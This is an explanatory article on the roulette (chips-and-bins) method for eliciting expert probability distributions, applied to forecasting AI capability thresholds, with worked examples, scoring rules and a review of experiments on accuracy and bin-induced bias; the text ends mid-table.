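# Eliciting forecasts of AI capability thresholds with the roulette (chips-and-bins) method

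## How the roulette method works

The roulette method turns an expert's beliefs about an unknown number into a probability distribution. The expert receives a fixed number of chips, often 20, and a row of bins, each covering one interval of values. She puts more chips in the bins she thinks are more likely to contain the number. With 20 chips, each chip represents a probability of 5%. The finished piles form a histogram of her beliefs. The method is also called trial roulette, chips and bins, or the histogram method.

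Governments and companies want to know when AI systems will reach capability thresholds, which are stated levels of performance such as finishing a day's programming work unaided. Nobody can calculate these dates from past data alone, so planners ask people, and AI researchers are the obvious choice. The quality of the answers depends on what the researchers know and how the question is asked, so forecasting AI calls for an elicitation method such as roulette.

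### Why ask for a whole distribution

A best guess is the easiest thing to ask an expert for, but it doesn't show how uncertain the expert is. *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, gives the example of two experts whose median for an unknown proportion is 0.50, meaning that each thinks the truth is equally likely to lie above or below it. One gives a 50% chance that the truth lies between 0.45 and 0.60, while the other gives the same chance to the wider range from 0.30 to 0.75. It would be unwise to rest an important decision on the second expert's estimate, but a customer who receives only the medians cannot tell the two apart. Adding "I'm pretty sure" does not help much, because people mean different things by it.

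An analyst can also use the distribution in further calculations, drawing thousands of values from it and running a model on each to see how uncertain the model's output is. In Bayesian statistics, the expert's distribution can serve as a prior, which is a probability distribution set before the data arrive. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, draw attention to cases where hardly any data will come, such as the failure rate of a new security system whose first failure is the event everyone wants to avoid. The decision then rests almost entirely on what the experts said, and much the same is true for a capability threshold that no AI system has yet reached.

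People are bad at reporting their own uncertainty. In some of the studies that Falconer and colleagues review, experts gave ranges that they were 95% sure of, but as few as 65% of those ranges contained the true value. Giving distributions that are too narrow is called overprecision, and much of the design of elicitation procedures is meant to reduce it.

The roulette method came from medicine, and Zondervan-Zwijnenburg et al. (2017), in *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, credit it to the biostatistician Sheila Gore. She described it in 1987 and used similar techniques to collect clinicians' opinions for trials of artificial surfactant and neutron therapy. Economists had asked a related question since 1968, when the survey now known as the Survey of Professional Forecasters first asked for the percentage chance that inflation would fall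 in each of several ranges.

### The procedure, step by step

A session normally has a facilitator who knows elicitation and one or more experts who know the subject. The facilitator first defines the quantity. This takes longer than one might expect, because experts must read the question the same way for their answers to be comparable. The statistician Anthony O'Hagan has experts agree on the wording before giving any numbers. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), he also recommends a practice question and a dossier of the relevant evidence, because people rely on whatever they remember most easily.

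The expert next sets the range by naming a lower and an upper limit, chosen so that she would be very surprised if the true value fell outside them. O'Hagan's test is to have her imagine someone reporting a value just beyond a limit. She can keep the limit if she would think the report must be mistaken, but should widen the range if she would find it believable. Starting with the extremes makes her consider the full spread of possibilities before she settles on the value she thinks most likely. With several experts, the facilitator uses the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit that anyone gave.

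The facilitator then divides the range into bins, typically about ten of equal width, and the expert distributes her chips among them. Dstl suggests using 10 to 20 chips. The proportion of chips in each bin represents the probability she assigns to that interval. Three chips in one bin and one in the next mean that she thinks the first interval is three times as likely as the second.

The equipment can be very simple. Rakow, O'Hagan and Buck (2006), in *Trial Roulette*, gave people poker chips and a printed grid. *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons’ Beliefs*, a study of vets' views on treating footrot in sheep, used 20 five-pence coins, each representing a probability of 0.05, with adhesive putty so that the vets could move them on a laminated sheet. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues used 20 small round stickers. They warned the experts not to overlap the stickers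 vertically, since the height of a pile represents probability, but one expert still spaced them unevenly until the facilitator noticed. *Expert predictions of changes in vegetation condition reveal perceived risks* describes a finer version on a spreadsheet, with 100 chips and ten bins based on each expert's own limits. The experts were asked to imagine 100 repetitions of the scenario and say how many would end in each bin.

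The piles of chips show the distribution, so the expert can see it as she builds it and move chips until it looks right to her. The facilitator then fits a smooth curve, called the fitted distribution, and shows it to her along with values she never stated, usually the 5th and 95th percentiles (the points with 5% of the probability below and above them, respectively). The facilitator asks her why the true value is unlikely to be that small or that large. The expert then confirms the curve or changes her chips.

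### Bins or quantiles

The main alternative is the quantile method, in which the expert supplies values for probabilities the facilitator has fixed, rather than using chips to assign probabilities to fixed values. She first gives her median. Then she gives a lower quartile, chosen so that the truth is as likely to fall below it as between it and the median, and an upper quartile in the same way. A variant uses tertiles, two points that divide the range into three equally likely parts.

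People tend to find quartiles strange at first. In January 2011 Dstl had four analysts use quartiles to estimate the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford, and the general view afterwards was that they had struggled to understand them. Quantiles further out in the tails cause a different problem. O'Hagan described to course participants a taxi journey to Heathrow that should take 33 minutes in usual traffic. He first asked some of them for a time they were 95% sure the trip would not exceed, and others for a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95% bound just give a number that feels safe.

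Chips avoid that question, and many experts find them easy to use. But *Comparison of Elicitation Approaches in Early Stage HTA Applied on Artificial Thymus* found the histogram method harder to understand than a simpler form with only four intervals, and recommended the simpler form for people who know little statistics.

O'Hagan prefers quartiles or tertiles to the roulette method because people spread probability too evenly over whatever bins they see, so the choice of bins affects the answer. People placing chips are also tempted to build a nice shape instead of thinking about probabilities. With quantiles, the expert supplies every number, so the facilitator cannot accidentally suggest one.

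Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021), in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, judged chips more favourably. They ran an experiment in which participants learned about a made-up medical treatment from simulated observations. Because everyone's information came from the simulation, the researchers could calculate the distribution a perfect reasoner would hold and compare each person's answer with it. The two methods represented uncertainty about equally well, with some preference for chips. This is decent evidence that chips can record what a person has just learned from data, but the experiment did not test the harder task of guessing at a date years ahead.

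Free software exists for both methods. O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which combines instructions, record forms and an R package. SHELF's *roulette*, a page in an older manual, describes a grid of ten bins on which the expert clicks to add chips. Oakley still maintains the package. The April 2026 release, SHELF (2026), added an app for running the whole protocol and a roulette-based display for recording a group's joint judgement. MATCH, a web tool by Oakley and Ed Morris, offers roulette and four other ways of entering judgements.

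### An invented example

Suppose at the end of 2026 a facilitator asks an AI researcher in which year an AI system will first complete, with 80% success, software tasks that would take a skilled programmer eight hours. A real version of the question would need to specify the set of tasks, who timed the programmers, how many attempts the system gets and who runs the test. Without those details, two researchers could give answers a year or more apart and both be right.

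The facilitator offers eight bins. Seven cover one year each, from 2027 to 2033, and the last is labelled "2034 or later, or never". The researcher places 20 chips in the bins, with 2, 4, 4, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 3 from left to right.

Adding up the chips from the left gives the probability that the threshold is reached by each date. She placed 2 + 4 = 6 chips in the bins up to the end of 2028, which gives 6 × 5% = 30%. The total up to the end of 2029 is 10 chips, or 50%, so her median is the end of 2029. The total up to the end of 2030 is 13 chips, or 65%. The three chips in the last bin amount to 15%.

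If the facilitator had asked for quartiles instead, a researcher with the same beliefs would have answered roughly autumn 2028, the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Those three dates take less time to collect than eight piles of chips, but the facilitator would have to ask separately to learn that she puts 15% on 2034 or later.

### Fitting the curve

Fitting a curve to the eight piles of chips gives a distribution with a value for every date. The curve is usually fitted by least squares to the cumulative probabilities, the running totals just calculated. SHELF's *Fit distributions to elicited probabilities* sets out the calculation. Using running totals makes sense because the researcher's chips specify the total at each bin's edge but not how the probability is spread within a year.

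Let t be the time in years from the start of 2027, so that the end of 2027 is t = 1 and the end of 2033 is t = 7. The chips supply seven points, each a time tᵢ with a cumulative probability pᵢ. The analyst picks a family of curves F(t; a, b), whose position and width depend on two numbers a and b, and looks for the values of a and b that make this sum as small as possible:

S(a, b) = Σ [F(tᵢ; a, b) − pᵢ]²

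Each term in the sum is the squared gap between the curve and the researcher's own figure. A computer adjusts a and b to reduce the sum until it can find no further improvement.

Her chips have a long tail of late dates, so a symmetric bell curve would fit poorly and would put some of the probability before 2027. A log-normal curve fits better. It treats the logarithm of the waiting time as normally distributed, so F(t) = Φ((ln t − a)/b), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The best values are about a = 1.09 and b = 0.81, which put the median at 2.98 years, almost exactly the end of 2029. The sum S is 0.0005. A log Student-t curve has the same form but replaces the normal curve with a heavier-tailed one. Its degrees of freedom set how heavy the tails are. With SHELF's default of three, the best values are about a = 1.10 and b = 0.68, and S is 0.0001.

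| By the end of | Chips in the bin | Researcher's total | Log-normal | Log Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2 | 10% | 8.8% | 10.4% |
| 2028 | 4 | 30% | 31.1% | 29.8% |
| 2029 | 4 | 50% | 50.3% | 50.1% |
| 2030 | 3 | 65% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 2031 | 2 | 75% | 73.9% | 74.6% |
| 2032 | 1 | 80% | 80.7% | 80.7% |
| 2033 | 1 | 85% | 85.5% | 84.8% |
| 2040 | none of its own | not stated | 97.2% | 94.5% |
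| 2050 | none of its own | not stated | 99.5% | 97.2% |

Up to 2033, the two curves differ by at most 1.6 percentage points, far less than the probability one chip represents. Either would fairly represent what she said. In SHELF's introductory example, a curve counts as acceptable even though it gives 28.3% where the experts said 25%.

The curves diverge after 2033. The log-normal curve gives a 0.5% chance that the threshold is still unmet at the end of 2050, and the log Student-t curve gives 2.8%. Their 99th percentiles fall in 2046 and the 2090s, respectively. The researcher's last three chips set the total probability after 2033 at 15%, but she did not specify how to spread it over later years. The software would pick the log Student-t curve because its S is smaller, so a difference of about one percentage point in the early years would determine the forecast for the second half of the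 century.

The problem is worse if the expert thinks the threshold may never be reached. Both curves climb towards 100%, which implies that it eventually will be. If one of her three chips meant "never", neither curve represents her view correctly. The facilitator could ask how many of the three chips mean "never", and then fit a curve to the rest of her chips.

The standard tools avoid the problem by requiring a closed range. MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool* instructs users to be certain that the quantity will not lie outside their limits. This is easy for a proportion, which has to lie between 0 and 1, but hard for the arrival date of a technology.

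### What the method takes for granted

The bins should cover every date the forecaster considers possible. The example has no bin for 2026, so a researcher who thinks an unreleased system has already passed the threshold has nowhere to put her chips. She will probably put them in 2027, and the analyst won't be able to tell. A closed range ending in 2033 would have forced the forecaster in the example to put three chips in years she considered less likely.

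The roulette method assumes that a forecaster would report the same beliefs if the facilitator had drawn the bins differently. Experiments show that this assumption often fails, so the choice of bins can influence the forecast. For example, a forecaster who sees seven single-year bins up to 2033 and one bin for all later years may take the layout as a hint about when AI is likely to reach the threshold.

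With 20 chips, each chip represents 5%, so someone who thinks an outcome has a 2% chance must report either 0% or 5%. This does little harm in the middle of a distribution. Rakow and colleagues compared 20 chips with 33 and found no systematic difference in people's answers. In the tails it can matter a great deal, because an empty bin means "impossible", and hardly anyone who leaves a bin empty means that. More chips reduce the problem, but they take more work and require distinctions that the expert may not be able to make, as I doubt that many people can tell a 3% belief from a 4% one.

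Finally, the expert must have a distribution to report. A weather forecaster who has issued thousands of probabilities may well have something like one. But an AI researcher who has never thought about 2031 separately from 2032 may be inventing one while placing the chips, and the histogram will look just as definite. Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues tried to check for this by asking their four experts about the same correlation again in different words, and letting them adjust their stickers afterwards. An expert whose two answers agree is consistent but may still be wrong.

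### Scoring and combining forecasts

Checking experts' accuracy requires known outcomes and a few standard measures. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In the example, the bins from 2028 to 2032 hold 14 chips, or 70% of the total. If the researcher made 40 forecasts with 70% ranges like this one and was well calibrated, the outcome would fall inside the range about 0.70 × 40 = 28 times. A single forecast cannot show whether the researcher is calibrated, because the outcome either falls inside the range or does not.

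Sharpness is how concentrated a distribution is, regardless of the outcome. The researcher put 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 chips, or 55%, on the three years from 2028 to 2030, while an even spread over all eight bins would put only 3 × 12.5% = 37.5% there. Sharpness is useful only when the forecaster is calibrated, because otherwise it is overprecision.

The Brier score measures both qualities at once. For a yes-or-no event, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The researcher gave a 30% probability that AI would reach the threshold by the end of 2028, so she scores (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it does and (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if it does not.

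The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q expects a score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q². The slope with respect to q is 2(q − p), so the expected score is lowest when q = p. If she believes the probability is 30%, she expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30% and 0.25 if she reports 10%.

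The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, and values closer to zero are better. If the threshold falls in 2029, the researcher scores ln 0.20 = −1.61. If it falls in 2032, where she put one chip, she scores ln 0.05 = −3.00. If she had left that bin empty, her score would be minus infinity, and her average would stay there however good her later forecasts were. Empty bins caused this problem when experts forecast Ebola cases.

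When several experts answer, an analyst often wants one distribution for the group. The linear pool combines their answers by averaging their probabilities in each bin. If the first researcher gives a 30% probability that the threshold will be reached by the end of 2028 and a second gives 10%, the pool with equal weights gives (30% + 10%)/2 = 20%. The weights can also differ, for instance according to how well each expert did on test questions.

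Averaging keeps disagreement visible. If one expert is sure of 2028 and another is sure of 2033, the pool has two humps and matches neither person's view. O'Hagan asks whose distribution such a result is, and prefers to have the experts discuss their reasons and then agree on what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing them. Bojke and colleagues recommend the linear pool with equal weights for health technology assessment, partly because seeking consensus can remove differences between experts that a decision-maker ought to know about. The pool's Brier score is also never worse than the average of its members' scores. If the threshold is reached by the end of 2028, the two researchers score 0.49 and 0.81, an average of 0.65, and their pool scores 0.64.

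## Tests of repeatability and accuracy: doctors and numbered balls

Researchers have tested the roulette method in two main ways. They have asked people the same question twice to see whether the answers agree, and they have shown people data from a known distribution to see whether their chips reproduce it.

### Asking the same doctors twice

The sticker procedure that Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues followed came from an earlier study of 12 specialists in pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). The study collected their opinions on whether warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, helps patients with this condition live longer. Each doctor marked a best estimate of the chance of surviving three years, then a lower and an upper limit, and then placed 20 stickers. They did this for patients taking warfarin and for patients not taking it. The median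 time was 10 minutes, and nobody needed more than 15. Eleven of the 12 found the stickers easy to use.

When the doctors repeated the task, the intraclass correlation between their two sets of answers was 0.93. This is the share of the variation that comes from differences between doctors, B/(B + W), where B is the variance between doctors and W is the variance within a doctor's repeated answers. Only the remaining 7% came from doctors changing their answers.

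A high correlation partly reflects disagreement among the doctors. If their estimates had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a correlation of 0.93 would mean that each doctor's answers scattered by about 4 points around that doctor's own average. If the standard deviation between doctors were only 3 points, the same scatter would give a correlation of about 0.35.

A check of internal validity, which compares answers that ought to agree, gave a weaker result. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The doctors scored between 0.54 and 0.57, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement.

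These figures don't measure whether the doctors were right about warfarin. A doctor who wrongly believes the drug raises survival by 20 points will put the stickers in the same wrong places both times, and may also remember where they put them the first time.

People who use poker chips to build histograms can give consistent judgments that are still biased. Rakow and colleagues collected over 700 distributions from 121 participants. In 141 comparisons where people assessed the same quantity on two occasions, the median correlation between their two histograms was 0.94. But participants also tended to give a range of values more probability when the researchers split it into more bins.

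Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and colleagues set a slightly harder test by rewording the question, so that people could not just repeat an answer they remembered. One expert marked a correlation of 0.73 between autistic pupils' cognitive potential and their school performance, but her answer to an indirect question implied 0.61. Another expert's answers were closer, at 0.68 and 0.71.

### A minute of numbered balls

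General-knowledge questions can measure accuracy because they have right answers. *Design of the experiments*, the protocol for Bojke and colleagues' experiment with simulated patients, points out that someone may get such a question wrong because of a mistaken belief or because of trouble expressing a sound belief as probabilities, and the questions can't distinguish between the two. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying all the information themselves, as Bojke and colleagues did.

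Goldstein and Rothschild (2014), in *Lay understanding of probability distributions*, did this with 619 adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants imagined a very large bag of ping-pong balls, each with a number from 1 to 10. They watched 100 numbers flash up, each for 0.6 seconds. The numbers came from one of six distributions. Two bunched up at one end of the scale, two leaned towards one end, one was symmetrical and one was flat. Participants then had to predict how the numbers on another 100 balls from the same bag would be distributed.

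One group clicked to place 100 virtual balls in ten bins, one bin for each number. Another group imagined the new balls lined up from smallest to largest and stated the numbers on the 1st, 11th, 26th, 50th, 75th, 90th and 100th balls. These numbers are fractiles, the values that mark off given shares of a distribution. Other groups stated the average or gave a range.

One of the six distributions had 11 ones, 23 twos, 24 threes, 19 fours, 12 fives, 7 sixes, 3 sevens and 1 eight. Someone who remembered it perfectly would put those numbers of balls in the bins. With the balls lined up in ascending order, the ones and twos take up the first 34 places and the threes take up places 35 to 58, so the 50th ball is a 3. The 90th ball, found the same way, is a 6. The researchers could therefore read every fractile off a participant's bins and compare it with the answers of people who had stated fractiles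 directly.

| Measure | 100 balls in bins | Direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fractiles exactly right | 49% | 26% |
| Fractiles wrong by 3 or more | 11% | 33% |
| Average error of one person's answer | 0.94 | 2.09 |
| Average error of the group's mean answer | 0.78 | 1.47 |
| Average shift when the same numbers came in another order | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Share of the distribution inside 80% ranges | about 82% | 48% to 65% |

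The people who answered direct questions gave answers that were biased towards the middle of the scale. When the correct fractile rose by 1, their answers rose by only 0.52 on average, compared with 0.91 for the people who placed balls. The order of the numbers, which was irrelevant to the task, also affected their answers more.

The last row of the table measures overprecision. The 80% ranges that people stated directly contained, on average, only 48% to 65% of the distribution, depending on the question and on whether the researchers first removed contradictory answers. The ranges from the bins contained about 82%. The typical range from the bins was off by only 8 percentage points, compared with 22 for the best of the direct questions, so the 82% average isn't mainly the result of large errors canceling out.

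Only about 40% of the people who stated seven fractiles gave them in a possible order. The rest gave contradictory answers, such as a 7 for the 75th ball and a 5 for the 90th, even though the balls are lined up from the smallest number to the largest. Bins prevent this mistake because each one holds zero or more balls, so the running total can never fall from left to right and the 90th ball can never be to the left of the 75th. The total must also be exactly 100, so people cannot report chances that add up to 130%.

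The bins method could make people look more competent than they are, since someone who is thoroughly confused will still produce a valid histogram. Goldstein and Rothschild therefore repeated the comparison without the contradictory answers. The remaining direct answers were much better, but their average error was still 26% larger than that of the people who placed balls. The bins no longer had an advantage for group averages, so someone who only wants a group average could do as well with direct questions, but would have to discard 60% of the answers.

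The researchers think that people remembered the numbers fairly well but that the direct questions distorted their answers. They also suggest that placing all 100 balls makes people search their memory for unusual values, which a quick answer would miss. The experiment did not test this explanation.

### Chips against other formats

Leemann, Stoetzer and Traunmüller (2021), in *Eliciting Beliefs as Distributions in Online Surveys*, borrowed this design and got a less favourable result for bins. About 3,600 people took part online. They watched the results of 100 invented local elections, each for about half a second, and then described the likely vote share in one of five formats:

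- The balls format asked them to place 100 balls in bins.
- The quartile format asked for the median and quartiles, and then let them check and correct their answers.
- Two interval formats asked for the most likely value and the chances of a result below or above fixed points. The points were 40% and 60% in the wide version and 45% and 55% in the narrow one.
- The Manski format, which the economist Charles Manski proposed, asked for the most likely value, the lowest and highest values they expected, and the chance of a result beyond each of those two limits.

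The researchers fitted a curve to the answers in each format and measured its distance from the true distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is the true density and q is the fitted one, the divergence is

D = ∫ p(x) ln[p(x)/q(x)] dx.

The divergence is zero when the two curves match and grows as q gives less probability to values that are common under p. The table shows it for each of the four distributions the researchers used.

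| Format | Symmetrical, narrow | Symmetrical, wide | Skewed, narrow | Skewed, wide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manski | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Quartiles | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Balls in bins | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Wide interval | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.46 | 1.31 |
| Narrow interval | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 1.48 |

The balls were least accurate on the narrow, skewed distribution. The true average vote share was 66.7%, but the curve fitted to the balls had an average of 60.2%, compared with 66.6% for the curve from the Manski questions. People also spread the balls too widely, with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points when the truth was 4.9. Only the quartile format produced overprecision.

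Differences between the two experiments may explain why the balls did worse here. Goldstein and Rothschild gave every number its own bin, so participants could almost rebuild the sample by keeping a tally. The election results were percentages, which people had to sort into ranges. The direct questions were also better this time. When Leemann and colleagues removed the step that let people correct their quartiles, the divergence on the wide, skewed distribution roughly doubled, from 0.47 to 0.98. Some of the balls' earlier advantage may therefore have come from comparing them with poor questions. Forecasts of AI dates are more like the election task, because the bins cover ranges and the distributions often have a long tail of late dates.

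Leemann and colleagues also tried the formats on a real forecast, asking 500 people what share of the popular vote Donald Trump would win in November 2020. The balls gave a distribution with a standard deviation of 13.1 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for quartiles and 5.4 for the Manski questions. Vote shares in American presidential elections vary much less than the balls implied. In the main experiment, the Manski questions took a median of 170 seconds, compared with 199 for the balls.

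Comparisons in medicine have mostly relied on what experts say they prefer. Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, interviewed seven prostate cancer specialists and asked what proportion of patients with a rare spinal complication of treatment would become paraplegic. Each specialist answered once by placing 20 crosses in a histogram and once with a hybrid method. In the hybrid method, specialists gave the lowest, highest and most likely values, then a probability for each of four intervals built from those values.

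One specialist gave up on the histogram, protesting, "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" The other six found the histogram slightly easier than the hybrid method, with median ratings of 4 and 3.5 out of 5. But they thought the hybrid method represented their beliefs slightly better, rating it 4.5 against 4 for the histogram. Five of the seven would choose the hybrid method next time, and one of those five said it had led to more careful thinking.

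The estimates also differed between formats. When the specialists were weighted equally, their combined distribution had a mean of 10% with the crosses and 14% with the hybrid method, and it was slightly narrower with the crosses. Nobody knew the true proportion, so the study cannot show which format was more accurate, and with six people the difference may be due to chance.

The drug company GSK used formal elicitation for over 30 studies in 2015 and 2016, according to *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017). GSK first asked experts for quartiles, but some misunderstood them and ended up with U-shaped distributions that did not reflect their beliefs.

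This can happen when an expert estimating a percentage thinks that "lower quartile" means the lowest plausible value. Suppose she gives 10, 50 and 90 as her lower quartile, median and upper quartile. Those answers put 25% of the probability between 0 and 10, 25% between 90 and 100, and 50% on the 80 points in between. Each point near the ends is then four times as likely as a point in the middle, although she meant that the ends were unlikely. With chips, she would see the two tall piles at the edges and move them.

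Training helped, but some problems remained, so GSK switched to chips for individual judgements. For the group's joint judgement, GSK still uses another method, in which the experts agree on the probability that the quantity is below each of three values.

Changing the format did not remove the experts' optimism. Dallow and colleagues report that when data are scarce, experts tend to describe the effect they hope a drug will have. Many of them have worked on the drug or treat patients who need it. GSK's facilitators show the experts how often drugs at the same stage have succeeded and ask them to justify their numbers. AI researchers can have similar stakes in the systems whose progress they forecast, and using chips would not stop them from reporting what they hope instead of what they believe.

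### From copying a sample to making a forecast

The main objection to the experiment with numbered balls is that participants had just seen the distribution they had to reproduce. Goldstein and Rothschild acknowledge that people usually rely on data they saw days, weeks or months earlier, and they expect both methods to become less accurate with time. The experiment is even less like forecasting a new AI capability, because a researcher has never seen 100 arrival dates for the same threshold. She has to reason from trends, experiments and hunches, and any mistake in her reasoning will affect how she fills the bins.

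The experiment still supports the narrower claim that if a person already has a distribution in mind, placing chips can record it with less distortion than a list of questions about percentiles. This is useful for AI forecasting because a badly worded question adds to any error already in the forecaster's beliefs. Leemann and colleagues' results suggest that a few well-chosen questions can sometimes record a belief even better than chips.

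In Bojke and colleagues' experiment with simulated patients, people had to draw conclusions from the data, not just copy it. The participants were 72 students, most of them undergraduates, with a health background or in clinical training. Each student acted as a doctor choosing between two pills, treated between 6 and 13 patients a day, and saw how many recovered. The students then gave a distribution for the proportion of all patients that the better pill would cure, which meant working out for themselves how much uncertainty the data left.

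The students were poor at this. In one version of the game, they saw 25 days of results for the better pill, or about 240 patients, and its success rate stayed the same. Their distributions typically had a standard deviation about four times as large as the data justified. In another version, they saw only 10 days of results and the success rate changed from day to day. Their distributions were only about half as wide as they should have been. Whether the students used chips or quartiles, their distributions were too wide in the first version and too narrow in the second.

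The students seem to have adjusted too little for the amount and quality of the evidence. Forecasting an AI threshold is more like the version with few, variable results, so the experiment gives some reason to expect researchers who place chips to be overprecise, although the students were novices.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, tested bins on future events. In their method, Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES), participants type a percentage for every interval instead of placing chips, and the percentages must add up to 100. In the first experiment, 103 people in Pittsburgh forecast the high temperature one month ahead, using three formats: SPIES with nine intervals, a directly stated 90% range, and the 5th and 95th percentiles. The 90% ranges that the researchers calculated from SPIES contained the actual temperature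 88% of the time, compared with 74% for each of the other two formats.

This is weaker evidence of nearly perfect calibration than it seems, because all the actual temperatures were between 67°F and 73°F, close to the middle of the scale. Anyone who put most of the probability in the central intervals would have been right. The forecasts were also far from independent, since 103 people were predicting almost the same number. In the second experiment, 116 people forecast the temperature in Washington. The SPIES ranges contained it 74% of the time, again much more often than the direct ranges (29%) but well short of 90%.

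For the third experiment, the researchers chose questions whose answers were spread across the whole scale. They asked 334 people in which year each of 16 American presidents was first elected, and the scale had one interval for each decade of the twentieth century. The SPIES ranges contained the right year 77% of the time, compared with 54% for ranges people gave directly. The SPIES ranges were also twice as wide (36 years compared with 18), and their midpoints were no closer to the right year.

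SPIES therefore made people's ranges wider without making their central estimates more accurate. Wider ranges are an improvement when people are overprecise, but they are easy to produce. Someone who knew nothing about presidents could spread the probability evenly over the ten decades. The resulting 90% range would be well calibrated, since it would contain the right answer about 90% of the time, but it would cover 90 years, which is too wide to be useful.

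Haran and colleagues argue that bins make people consider values they would otherwise overlook. As evidence, they report that people who used SPIES first later gave wider direct ranges, averaging 21 years instead of 16. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suggest instead that people who see a row of bins may feel they are supposed to put something in most of them, including bins they consider impossible. Their ranges would then widen without any change in what they believe.

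To separate the two explanations, Hu and Simmons measured confidence the same way for everyone. In one of their ten experiments, American football fans predicted how many points a team would score in an upcoming game. Some gave probabilities for eight ranges of scores, some gave a 90% range, and some did neither. All then rated how likely their prediction was to be within five points of the result. They also chose between taking 20 cents and betting on their prediction for a chance to win 40 cents.

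Across the ten experiments, filling in the bins usually made people more confident in their predictions and sometimes made no difference. If it had made them consider other outcomes, they should have become less confident. Hu and Simmons, who had expected confidence to fall, concluded that dividing up the probability tends to strengthen the belief a person already has. They also failed to reproduce the wider direct ranges that Haran and colleagues had found after SPIES.

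The fans' bets are another reason to doubt that the width of a distribution measures how sure someone feels. Betting correlated modestly with confidence ratings (0.28), but only weakly with the width of ranges calculated from the bins (−0.11) and hardly at all with the width of directly stated ranges.

A planner who uses only the histogram may not care how confident the forecaster feels, as long as the distribution contains the truth as often as it should. The ranges from SPIES were wider than direct ranges and contained the truth more often, whatever the cause. But if people widen their distributions because they see empty bins to fill, the width of a forecast will depend on how many bins the facilitator draws and where.

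## Experiments in which changing the bins changed the forecast

The effect of extra bins in Rakow and colleagues' poker-chip studies is an example of partition dependence, which means that the probability a person states for an outcome depends partly on how someone else has divided up the possibilities.

### Starting from equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, demonstrated partition dependence in five studies, both for lists of separate events and for continuous quantities. They think people start by giving every listed possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know, so their answers stay too close to equal probabilities.

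The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but expertise in probability did not remove it. Leading experts in decision analysis, which relies on asking people for probabilities, showed it too. Earlier researchers had suggested that similar results may arise because listing an event brings it to mind, because the categories are ambiguous, or because people take the list as a hint about what the questioner expects. Fox and Clemen concluded that these explanations could not fully account for what they found.

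Wording can have the same effect without visible bins. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week brings two possibilities to mind, and splitting the probability equally between them gives Sunday 1/2. Asking which day will be the hottest brings seven to mind, so an equal split gives Sunday 1/7. In 2003, Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich had people read part of a recommendation letter and estimate the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a field of candidates.

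Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans. They found the effect again in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job applicant, but not in a study where people chose between two options with real rewards. Espinosa (2025), in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, notes that seven of the eleven effects went in the original direction but were smaller, and only one matched the original size. The original groups had between 20 and 74 people each, and effects found in small studies are often larger than the true effects.

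Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, describe the stated probability as a mixture of belief and equal shares. For one bin,

P = w/n + (1 − w)S.

Here P is the probability the expert states, n is the number of bins, S is the probability she would state if the bins did not influence her, and w is the weight on equal shares. She reports S when w is 0 and gives every bin 1/n when w is 1.

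The AI researcher has eight bins, and the last covers dates after 2033. If S for those dates is 15% and w is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, she would state 0.3/8 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 14%. If the facilitator splits the late period into four bins, making eleven in all, the late dates get four equal shares. Their total becomes 4 × 0.3/11 + 0.7 × 0.15, or about 21%. Her stated probability for dates after 2033 has risen by half, although her beliefs have not changed.

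### Coin flips

Coin flips have known odds, so researchers can compare each answer with the truth. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, told people that a computer had generated a million sets of ten fair coin flips, then asked what percentage of the sets contained various numbers of heads. The participants were 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and, in a second experiment, 308 students at Berkeley. Accurate answers improved their chances of winning a prize.

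About 25% of such sets contain exactly five heads. The average answers depended on how many bins people saw:

| Bins for ten flips | Food-court customers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (five heads, anything else) | 39% | 34% |
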